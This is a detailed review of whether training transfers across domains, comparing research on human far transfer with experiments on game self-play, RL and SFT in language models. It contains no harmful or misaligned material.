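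Sala and Gobet ran two such experiments in Italian primary schools. In the first, 233 children had either 25 hours of lessons in chess or draughts (checkers), or only their usual classes. They then took a six-problem mathematics test. After adjusting for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the draughts group 1.75 and the others 1.83, differences small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment, with 52 children, replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science lessons with chess or the board game Go for some of them. The chess group scored 2.30 and the children who kept their normal lessons scored 2.60, which was also not a significant difference.

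Both experiments were small, and in the first the researchers did not assign classes at random. But Sala and Gobet also describe a much larger British trial, in which Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned classes to a year of chess lessons or none. A year after the lessons ended, the 1,965 children who had learned chess did no better in public examinations in mathematics, science and literacy than the 1,900 who had not. Selection is therefore the better explanation of chess players' high scores. The trials cannot rule out some benefit from a master's thousands of hours of practice, since the British children had only 25 to 30 hours of lessons.

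### How well the explanations fit language models

In Zhang and colleagues' programming experiment, a model's gain mostly shrank as the test problems lost features of the training problems, as the theory of common elements would predict. But a language model's tasks may have more elements in common than a person's do, because the model receives every task as text and responds by writing more text. Practice that strengthens a habit of checking each step could help in any subject where steps can be checked, while practice that mainly strengthens the recognition of one type of programming problem will help very little elsewhere. Both results would fit the theory, so researchers have to find out what a particular kind of training changes.

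Chunking partly makes up for a memory limit that language models don't have in the same form. A chess master has to compress a position to remember it, while a model can keep an exact description in its input. But recognising patterns also helps the master choose moves, and some AI systems do something similar. AlphaZero's network, whose skill was confined to one game, picks out promising moves as soon as it receives a position. A language model that has practised thousands of contest problems may likewise have learned to match each type of problem with a method. This is the main argument for expecting its gains to consist of domain-specific patterns.

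A model could also fail to recognise that a method applies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain disappeared when the same task had a new story, much like the change from fortress to tumour. The model may have learned a method tied to the original wording, or it may have learned the general method without recognising where to use it. Researchers could test this by giving the trained model and an untrained copy the same hint, which names the method. If the hint helped the trained model much more, the problem would be elicitation, which means getting a model to reliably use an ability it already has.

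### Differences between models and people

One argument against using people as a guide to AI models is that a language model uses a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every subject. Practice in mathematics therefore changes the weights the model uses to answer legal questions. This probably affects its legal answers, but not necessarily for the better. For example, supervised fine-tuning made Zhang and colleagues' model worse at other contest problems. People also use one brain for chess and mathematics, yet chess lessons don't seem to improve their mathematics.

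A model can also train for far longer than a person does in a course. AlphaProof had millions of formal statements to practise on, while the trials of chess lessons lasted a few dozen hours at most. If far transfer appears only after an enormous amount of practice, the human experiments would have missed it. But longer practice could also make a skill narrower. Sala and Gobet point to evidence that experts' knowledge becomes more specific as they improve, which makes transfer less likely. The effect of more training might depend on whether it covers a wide range of problems or the same few types.

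A third difference between people and models is how much room they have to improve. Gobet and Sala cite considerable research indicating that training programmes cannot raise people's fluid intelligence or working-memory capacity, whereas developers have repeatedly raised models' general ability by changing the size of the network, the data and the training method. So a null result in adults may be weak evidence about models. But Sala and Gobet chose to study children partly because their abilities are still developing, and the better-controlled studies still found little or no far transfer. Room to improve is evidently not enough if the practice doesn't develop the general ability.

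A model's training as a whole may be more like schooling than like a brain-training course. Pretraining covers most subjects people write about, and schooling, which is also broad, raises scores on general cognitive tests. Narrow practice after pretraining is more like a specialist course taken after finishing school. Reinforcement learning across many kinds of task would be closer to schooling, but any general gain from it would be evidence that broad training helps, not that skill transfers from mathematics or programming alone.

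### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, has argued that models are narrow in a way familiar from people. In the podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he and Dwarkesh Patel discussed why models did so well on difficult tests yet had so little economic effect. Sutskever gave the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

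Sutskever suggested two causes. Reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or companies might choose training tasks with published tests in mind, so scores rise more than usefulness does, especially if models generalise poorly.

Sutskever described two students to explain why high scores might not carry over. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but more extreme, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

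The story compares two different people. The second student did well after little practice because of an ability they already had, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor. This is selection again, as with chess masters and intelligence tests. The story gives a good reason to treat a high score after heavy practice as weaker evidence of general ability than the same score after light practice. It does not show that the 10,000 hours made the first student worse at other work, or that they failed to help. Showing either would require comparing the student with an equally able one who had spent the time differently.

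Patel replied by asking what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. He suggested that pretraining might already supply the equivalent of the 10,000 hours, since the text contains so much relevant practice. He also mentioned a proposal that pretraining corresponds to childhood, when people learn about the world before they do economically useful work. On this view, a model is like a student with a very broad education who then practises for contests. A narrow training run need not produce a narrow model, because a company can train the same model on many other subjects as well, whereas the human student gives up 10,000 hours of other learning to practise.

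Sutskever doubts that pretraining has a human counterpart. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but he thinks the teenager understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He also doubts that evolution can fully explain why people learn so well. It may have prepared them for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have shaped those skills, so people may have a better way of learning. If that is right, a broad education does less for a model than for a person. Sutskever offered no experiment to support this, and he was describing the mistakes of models in late 2025.

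Patel also raised the option of adding training tasks for whatever the model lacks, such as good judgement about a codebase. This could produce a more capable model even if Sutskever is right about generalisation. But developers would be training each skill separately, and for many skills they would need a verifier that nobody has. Patel contrasted this with finding a way for learning in one setting to improve performance in another, which far transfer would require.

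### What research on people can contribute

There is still a reasonable case for using people as a reference class, a group of similar cases from which to form a first estimate, because they are the only other learners with broad abilities whose transfer researchers have studied for a century. Sala (2017) concluded in *Once Upon a Time There Was Far Transfer* that the failure of trained skills to generalise across domains seems to be a constant in human cognition. If Sutskever is right that models generalise much worse than people, the human results might even overstate how well skills transfer in models.

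However, the differences above are large enough that the human results should count only as a starting expectation. They suggest that practice will help a model more with similar tasks than with distant ones. A claim of far transfer needs direct evidence, which a high score on the trained task does not provide. Good experiments on models should quickly outweigh the human results, because they measure the models themselves.

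The human studies also offer a standard for such experiments. Sala and Gobet regard a test before training and two control groups, one active and one passive, as the minimum. For a language model, the passive control is an unchanged copy. The active control is a copy given the same amount of a different training, which ideally differs only in the feature that is supposed to cause the transfer. Expecting to improve can't raise a model's scores, but any further training might teach it to write longer answers or use the format the test requires. Without the active control, researchers could mistake such effects for better reasoning.

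A correlation between gains is also not enough to show transfer. Some psychologists have argued that memory training must improve reasoning, because the people who improve most at the memory exercise also improve most on reasoning tests. Gobet and Sala reply that such a correlation can arise even if the training has no effect. For the same reason, if the models that gained most in mathematics also gained most in law, that would not show that one gain caused the other.

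Research on people cannot supply a transfer ratio for a model. Its effect sizes are mostly in standard deviations of human scores, which have no direct equivalent for a single model tested before and after training. They also usually cover only the gain on the untrained task, but a ratio requires the gain on the trained task too. The ratio would also depend on the human activity chosen for comparison. Studies of memory exercises suggest a ratio near zero for distant skills, while the reading trial by Fuchs and colleagues suggests a much higher one for mathematical word problems. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning on mathematics resembles either activity.

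## Self-play in games

Games are well suited to studying transfer from a self-improvement loop because the verifier is reliable and self-play supplies opponents of the right strength. The best-known systems of the late 2010s started with only the rules of a game, and each trained network's skill stayed within that game. More recent experiments start from language models. Practice at games raises these models' scores in mathematics and logic, but most of the gain seems to have little to do with the games themselves.

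### Systems trained from nothing

AlphaZero, from 2017, looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network's output to decide which continuations to explore. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, give the rule for this choice in the form that AlphaZero's successor MuZero uses. At each step, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

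*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the position and *Q* is the average estimated result of the continuations that the search has tried after move *a*. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves. The factor *c* grows slowly with that total. The search therefore favours moves that have led to good results, but it also gives a bonus to moves with a high *P* that it has rarely tried.

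Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.3, and the search has tried 100 continuations, 80 starting with A and 5 with B. If *c* is 1, the bonus is about 0.07 for A and 0.5 for B. The search will try B next unless B's average result so far is more than about 0.43 below A's, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is +1.

When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes a training target for the network. If B turns out well and gets 70% of the visits, training pushes the network's probability for B from 0.3 towards 0.7. The next search then starts from better guesses, so it can find better moves. Researchers call this pattern expert iteration, because the search acts as a slow expert that improves the decision in one position, and the network acts as an apprentice that learns to make similar decisions quickly in many positions. MuZero,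 from 2020, follows the same pattern but searches using a model it has learned of how the game unfolds, an approach that also allowed it to play Atari video games.

AlphaZero's method worked well in three quite different games. According to Silver and colleagues, the chess network overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Once fully trained, it won 28 games of a 100-game match between them and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The shogi network beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and the Go network beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40.

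The researchers used the same network design for all three games and nearly the same settings, changing only the amount of random exploration to suit the typical number of legal moves. They also wrote a description of each game's board and moves for the network. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. But each game still needed its own network, so the skill itself was not general.

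AlphaZero trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the experiment did not test transfer between games, such as whether a network that already played chess would have learned shogi faster. It does show that a system can become superhuman in one domain without acquiring any competence elsewhere. A high score in a game is therefore no evidence of general capability.

### Unseen levels and variety of training

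A system's skill may not extend even to other levels of the game it trained on. Many video-game benchmarks test a system on the same levels it trained on, so it could do well by memorising them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates an almost unlimited supply of levels. The researchers trained systems on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, for the same total number of steps, and tested them on new levels.

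Systems trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many of the games, adding more training levels eventually improved performance on the training levels too, which suggests that the systems were learning something they could reuse across levels.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained a system on levels that always came in the same order, and it had to pass each one to reach the next. It became competent at the first several levels of most games. When they put the levels in random order, they found that the system had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Larger networks generalised better, so network size mattered as well as variety of training.

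All of this is near transfer, since the new levels belong to the same game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the XLand project, which varied the games as well. Its systems practised in simulated 3D worlds where a program generated the landscape and the rules of the multiplayer games. Each generation of systems learned from the best one in the previous generation. The systems became competent at many games they had never played. They failed completely on only a small percentage of the test tasks, and those tasks were impossible for people too. "Generally capable" in the title refers to these simulated games, and the systems had no means of answering a question about mathematics or law.

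Varied practice leads to broader skill, at least across the kinds of task that the training varies. There is little reason to expect the skill to spread further in a system trained from scratch. A language model is different because it can already attempt most tasks before self-play begins.

### Language models that play games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three short text games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a very small version of poker) and a negotiation game about trading resources. One model plays both sides. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, it gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

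Some games are easier to win from one side than the other, so the training method subtracts the average result for that game and side from each result. If the player who moves first in Tic-Tac-Toe has been averaging 0.4, a win as first player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

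With the correction, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5. This gain of 10.5 points was the largest of the five models tested. Two other base models gained 10.1 and 8.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers gained 1.4.

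Imitation was less effective than self-play. When the 4-billion-parameter model learned from 25,000 games played by a larger model instead of playing its own, it reached 39.7. Another model practised only against a fixed opponent, a small Gemini model. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. An opponent that keeps improving prevents this, much as new levels prevented memorisation in Procgen.

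To find out what carried over, Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the self-play model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. In poker, for example, a player with the lowest card can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. The model calculated expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures fit the theory of common elements, because dividing a problem into cases is useful in far more of mathematics than calculating the value of a bet. However, they cannot show that practising case analysis in games caused the higher scores.

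It is also unclear how much the model learned about games. Its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose by an average of 29 points in the three training games, which would give a transfer ratio of about 0.36 if win rates and test scores were comparable. But before training, the model won less often at Tic-Tac-Toe and poker than a program that moved at random, perhaps because many of its replies did not contain a legal move. After training, it won 59.5% of its matches across six games, three of which it had not trained on, while an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%. Much of the improvement may therefore be in following instructions and giving usable answers, which would help on almost any test.

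In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage transfer directly. They used the same three games but had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of the matches. A win counted for more if the reasoning used general ideas, such as expected value, than if it relied on a rule of thumb like "King beats Queen". The model also got a small reward for reasoning that built on its earlier turns. The trained model averaged 47.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the base model and 41.9 in their own replication of SPIRAL.

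However, Liu and colleagues had reported a better result for SPIRAL, an average of 44.5 on the eight benchmarks the two studies share, slightly above Stratagem's 43.3. The difference between the two methods is thus no larger than the difference between two laboratories' runs of SPIRAL. Some of the benchmarks are also very small. Stratagem's score on the 2024 AIME doubled from 10% to 20%, but this means only three more correct answers out of 30.

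Both studies found that a single game gives most of the benefit. Training on poker alone raised SPIRAL's model to 43.4, a gain of 9.4 of the 10.5 points. With Stratagem, each of the three games alone gave at least three-quarters of the gain from all three. If each game taught a distinct skill, adding more games should have helped more.

Games can also improve models that work with images. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the video game Snake and on a puzzle about how far an object has been rotated. The training used reinforcement learning without self-play. The model chose moves in positions that another program had generated and was rewarded for correct answers. The table shows its scores after training on both games.

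| Type of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Counting and arithmetic with pictures of 3D objects | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

Two controls show that the model needed correct feedback and a suitable training method. Training on Snake alone raised the average on the first three types of test from 49.1 to 62.3. The average was 49.4 when randomly chosen moves were marked as correct, and it fell from 49.1 to 47.2 with supervised fine-tuning on the same game data.

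The largest gain, on pictures of 3D objects, does not require training on games, because several similar models trained on mathematics and other reasoning problems scored 79 to 83 on the same tests. The instructions for Snake contained mathematical hints, such as advice to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without them, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points.

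### GameSmith and its controls

If gains like these come from games, more games should produce larger gains, and other training should not produce the same ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *GAMESMITH*. They had GPT-5 invent two-player games based on SPIRAL's three, which involve placing marks on a grid, betting and negotiating. Fixed code handles the rewards and any hidden information, so an error in a new game cannot corrupt either.

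A model from a different company then wrote its own version of each game from the same description. If the two versions ever gave different results for the same moves, Li and colleagues rejected the game. They kept 26 new games, making 29 families with the original three. Changing the rules, board sizes and symbols produced 336 variants, such as a version of Tic-Tac-Toe that forbids opening in the centre.

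Training had two stages. In the first, called distillation, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and the smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model played against itself and learned from the results. Li and colleagues compared the first stage with three controls that used the same teacher:

- **Non-game problems.** The teacher solved problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics. The training data included only its correct solutions and contained the same amount of text as the game data.
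- **SPIRAL's three games.** The teacher played only the original games, again producing the same amount of text.
- **Moves without reasoning.** The training data came from the new games, but without the teacher's explanations.

The table gives the average score on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The final column shows the effect of adding self-play after distillation on the new games.

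| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | New games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, distillation on the new games added 17.0 points and distillation on the non-game problems added 15.3, so only 1.7 points, about 10% of the gain, can be credited to the games. Games beat the non-game problems by 3.1 points for the larger Qwen model and 3.3 for GLM. For Mistral-Nemo, the non-game problems worked better by 5.8 points, and game training lowered its score on a set of difficult science questions from 32.2 to 20.1.

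The non-game problems serve as an active control. Like the games, they came with step-by-step reasoning by a much stronger model, which is probably what helped in both cases. The control without reasoning supports this explanation, since it lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 28.8 by teaching the model to answer immediately instead of working the answer out. Imitating a good reasoner could have taught the model to reason or elicited an ability it already had.

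Game transcripts produced slightly larger gains than the non-game problems in three of the four models, even though the games looked nothing like the benchmark questions. The non-game problems were much like those questions, although Li and colleagues had removed any that matched them closely.

| Subject | Before training | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | New games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
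| Mathematics | 32.5 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Knowledge | 42.9 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Logic | 54.9 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 83.4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 59.5 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 78.4 |

Training on the new games led to mathematics scores about 5 points higher than training on the non-game problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher did a good deal of arithmetic while playing, since many of the betting and negotiation games have complicated scoring rules. Arithmetic would then be an element common to the games and the mathematics test. The result may also mean that the mathematics problems were not very good training material for this model. Comparing the games with other sets of problems could test this.

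The new games brought no improvement over SPIRAL's three in logic or spatial reasoning. SPIRAL's games already gave the model plenty of practice at deduction and at tracking a changing position.

### What self-play and variety added

Only the second stage, in which the model plays against itself, is a self-improvement loop. In distillation, the smaller model learns from a stronger one. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 62.5 to 64.9, which is 2.4 points of the total gain of 19.4, or about 12%. More than half of those 2.4 points came from the three logic benchmarks, which Li and colleagues consider the closest to the decisions in the games. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points in the other three models.

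No control group had a second stage of reinforcement learning on non-game problems, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra points required games. The self-play scores also come from a selected training checkpoint, which could inflate them, although Qwen3-4B-Base stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint tested.

Self-play on hundreds of variants also needed a better way to judge results. SPIRAL keeps a separate average for each game and side, but a model that plays each variant only a few times gives it little to average. With this method, self-play on the new games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues replaced the average with the baseline

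*b* = (*K*·*ȳ* + *κ*·*m*) / (*K* + *κ*)

where *ȳ* is the average result of the *K* other recent plays of the same game from the same side, and *m* is a prediction based on results from all the games. The constant *κ* sets how much weight the prediction gets. With *K* and *κ* both equal to 4, as in the main experiments, the two count equally. If the model averaged 0.5 in the other four plays and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. A win then counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3, before a further adjustment for how good each position was.

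The experiment that varied the number of game families gives clearer evidence that variety helps. With the number of recorded games held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after distillation on 4 families and 63.5 after distillation on 23. The largest improvement came between 4 and 8 families. With all 29 families, adding more plays of the same games raised the score from 57.0 to 62.3 over about the first 1,000 recorded games, after which it levelled off.

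The full set of 29 families scored 62.5 in the main comparison, slightly less than the 23 families here, so differences of about a point are probably too small to interpret. The 4.4-point difference between 4 and 23 families is more convincing, particularly because Li and colleagues averaged over three random choices of families.

The benefit may arise partly because a small set of games stops providing useful feedback. When the models practised only on SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31%, and a draw gives little information about which side reasoned better. On the new games, the share stayed at or below about 15%. Practising on a variety of games also makes tricks that work in only one game less valuable, as new levels did in Procgen.

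The training also made the model better at unfamiliar variants. After distillation on the new games, Qwen3-4B-Base won 39.7% of its best-of-three series against its instruction-tuned version, and self-play raised this to 42.5%. It was still the weaker player, so its gains in mathematics and logic did not require great skill at games.

### Learning from an expert's search

Molfetta and colleagues took a different approach, which they call Self-Play Search Distillation. They trained a separate MuZero-style program for each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They then turned the programs' searches into text for training a language model. The text describes the move the program chose, an alternative it evaluated and what would follow from each. Other exercises cover the board itself, such as which moves are legal.

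The best-performing version uses a form of on-policy training. The language model first writes its own answer to a position. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the expert's explanation, then estimates how likely each next word should be, and training moves the model towards those estimates.

For comparison, Molfetta and colleagues used the same procedure with moves from a rule bot, a program that follows fixed rules and does no search. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and win rates in 15 board games not used in training.

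| Model | Maths before | Maths, rule bot | Maths, expert search | Wins before | Wins, rule bot | Wins, expert search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

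Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 12.5 points in mathematics when trained on the expert's searches and by 9.8 points when trained on the rule bot's data. Training without any search therefore produced nearly 80% of the mathematics gain and two-thirds of the gain in unfamiliar games. The rule bot's data also came from board games, so this control isolates the effect of search but doesn't show how much the model would have gained from non-game training. Almost all the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each model played few test games, so the difference between 35% and 45% is uncertain.

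The training method mattered about as much as the source of the moves. Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's explanations raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to only 30.3 and its win rate to 20%, while its share of legal moves fell from 65% to 35%. In a separate comparison with the same number of training steps, a set of games with many rule variants produced a mathematics score of 39.2, compared with 36.6 for the basic set.

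In the other models, practice at games led to near transfer to new games but little far transfer to mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B won slightly more games but made no progress in mathematics. When Qwen3-8B could think, meaning that it wrote out its reasoning at length before answering, its win rate rose by 9 points and its mathematics score by 0.1.

Switching thinking on, with no training, raised Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 48.3 to 74.9. None of the game training described here raised a model's average score on written mathematics problems by as much, which suggests why base models benefit most. A base model does not yet reason reliably at length, so many kinds of practice can improve its scores, but games add less once a model can reason this way. GLM-4-9B is a partial exception. It had already received instruction training and still gained 10.8 points from distillation on GameSmith's games,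 although 7.5 of those points came from non-game problems.

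## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code: effects on other subjects

Researchers apply RLVR to mathematics and programming far more often than to games, because both subjects have many problems whose answers a program can check. Several groups have trained models on one subject and tested them on others, including science, medicine, law and everyday instructions. They disagree about how far the gains spread, partly because they started from different models and trained them for different lengths of time.

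### Training on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues first surveyed more than 20 open models that other teams had trained to reason. They sorted 12 benchmarks into three categories: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical questions), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. They calculated the Transferability Index separately for the two non-mathematics categories. A negative index means a model got worse at those tasks while improving at mathematics.

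The published results cover nine models trained with SFT and six trained with reinforcement learning. Eight of the nine SFT models improved at other reasoning tasks, but all nine got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. All six reinforcement learning models improved at other reasoning tasks, and five also improved at tasks that need little reasoning.

This comparison is biased towards reinforcement learning because the models had different starting points. Seven of the SFT models started from models that already followed instructions well, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models, which had less of that ability to lose. The groups that built the models also used different training data.

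Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by SFT on solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had generated with extended reasoning. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer. The table shows the scores.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
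|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics: AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics: MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics: OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
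| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising false content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods produced similar gains in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved every other score, whereas SFT lowered six of the eight.

The reinforcement learning model's index is 79.6 for other reasoning and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning. As with the SFT model discussed earlier, one benchmark accounts for most of each figure. Planning accounts for 87% of the relative gain in the first group, and questions about a passage account for 88% in the second. Without those two benchmarks, the indices would be about 15 and 5.

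The base model scored about 10% on both of these benchmarks. That is probably worse than guessing on the multiple-choice planning questions, so some of the improvement may come from giving answers in the required form. If gains are measured in points and both benchmarks are left out, the average gain is 26 in mathematics, 9.5 in other reasoning and 4 in the remaining tasks. The transfer ratios are then about 0.36 for other reasoning and 0.15 for the remaining tasks, which still suggests transfer, but much less than the index implies.

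### Drift and on-policy training

In the later conference version of their paper, Huan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to on-policy training, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervision. A model trained on its own answers mostly changes how often it uses ways of answering it already had. If it is trained on another model's solutions, it has to learn phrases and habits it would rarely have chosen. Because it uses the same weights for every subject, these new habits can appear where they don't help. Board-game experiments by Molfetta and colleagues also support on-policy training, since learning from corrections to the model's own answers worked better than imitating an expert's explanations.

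To look for such side effects, Huan and colleagues measured how much training had changed each model. They gave the original and trained models the same questions and recorded the hidden states, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. They used principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states to the two dimensions along which the states varied most. They then averaged the results over all layers and calculated the distance between the original model's average and the trained model's. The table includes a third copy, trained by SFT on solutions written without extended thinking.

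| Training | Drift, mathematics | Drift, other reasoning | Drift, little reasoning | Average score, little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, long thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no extended thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

They also compared outputs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.019 for the reinforcement learning model and 0.283 for the SFT model without extended thinking. On mathematics problems, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

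Another measure is how highly the original model would have ranked each word that the trained model writes. The average shift in rank was 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after the same kind of SFT. In one example from Huan and colleagues, the prompt asks for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. After reinforcement learning, only 14 words or parts of words had changed rank, including the brackets and "formally". After SFT, 158 had changed, including many instances of "Wait", as if the model were working on a hard problem.

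Some of that difference must come from the SFT model's longer answers, which contain more words to count. Drift in hidden states is also a poor predictor of performance. On the tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning and SFT with long thinking produced almost the same drift, but their average scores differed by 32 points. SFT without long thinking drifted about three times as far as SFT with it, yet scored 8 points higher. Drift may therefore accompany a loss of ability without causing it.

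### How short training runs can mislead

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT can transfer well if it lasts long enough. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B, using 20,480 examples with long reasoning and correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics, gained little in programming and science, and become worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found.

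With training extended to eight passes, scores on several untrained subjects fell early, recovered, and ended above the base model's. A researcher who stopped during the dip would have concluded that SFT damages other abilities. At first the model wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate, which suggests that it had copied the appearance of careful reasoning before learning to reason carefully.

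Huan and colleagues' SFT run updated the model about 140 times, using 512 examples each time, while Ren and colleagues made 640 updates with 256 examples each. Repeating examples also helped. In runs of 640 updates with smaller batches, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9, compared with 46.8 for one pass through 20,000.

Training time cannot explain the whole disagreement. On the test of recognising false content, Huan and colleagues' SFT model scored 2.3%, far below what guessing between true and false should achieve. Ren and colleagues' model, trained in a single pass with small updates, scored 75.2% on the same benchmark. Even the untrained base model scored 54.7% in Ren and colleagues' tests but 35.7% in Huan and colleagues' tests. The two groups probably prompted the models or extracted their answers differently, so some of the apparent forgetting may be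 a failure to answer in the expected form.

The content of the training data made a large difference too. Ren and colleagues compared four datasets, each with about 20,000 examples:

| Training data, eight passes | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
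| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same problems with human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 46 from 3, 7 and 25 (3 × 7 + 25). The game teaches hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, but practicing it improved the AIME score far more than training on short solutions to real mathematics problems did. The human-written solutions were often of poor quality and left out steps, and training on them reduced every score in the table.

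In another comparison, training on programming problems with long reasoning raised the AIME score to 60.3, a gain 89% as large as the one from training on mathematics. Training on mathematics improved programming scores 60% as much as training on programming did. These results suggest that the model mostly learned to reason at length, which helps in both subjects, along with some knowledge specific to each. It learned this from a larger model, however, so the experiment was not a self-improvement loop.

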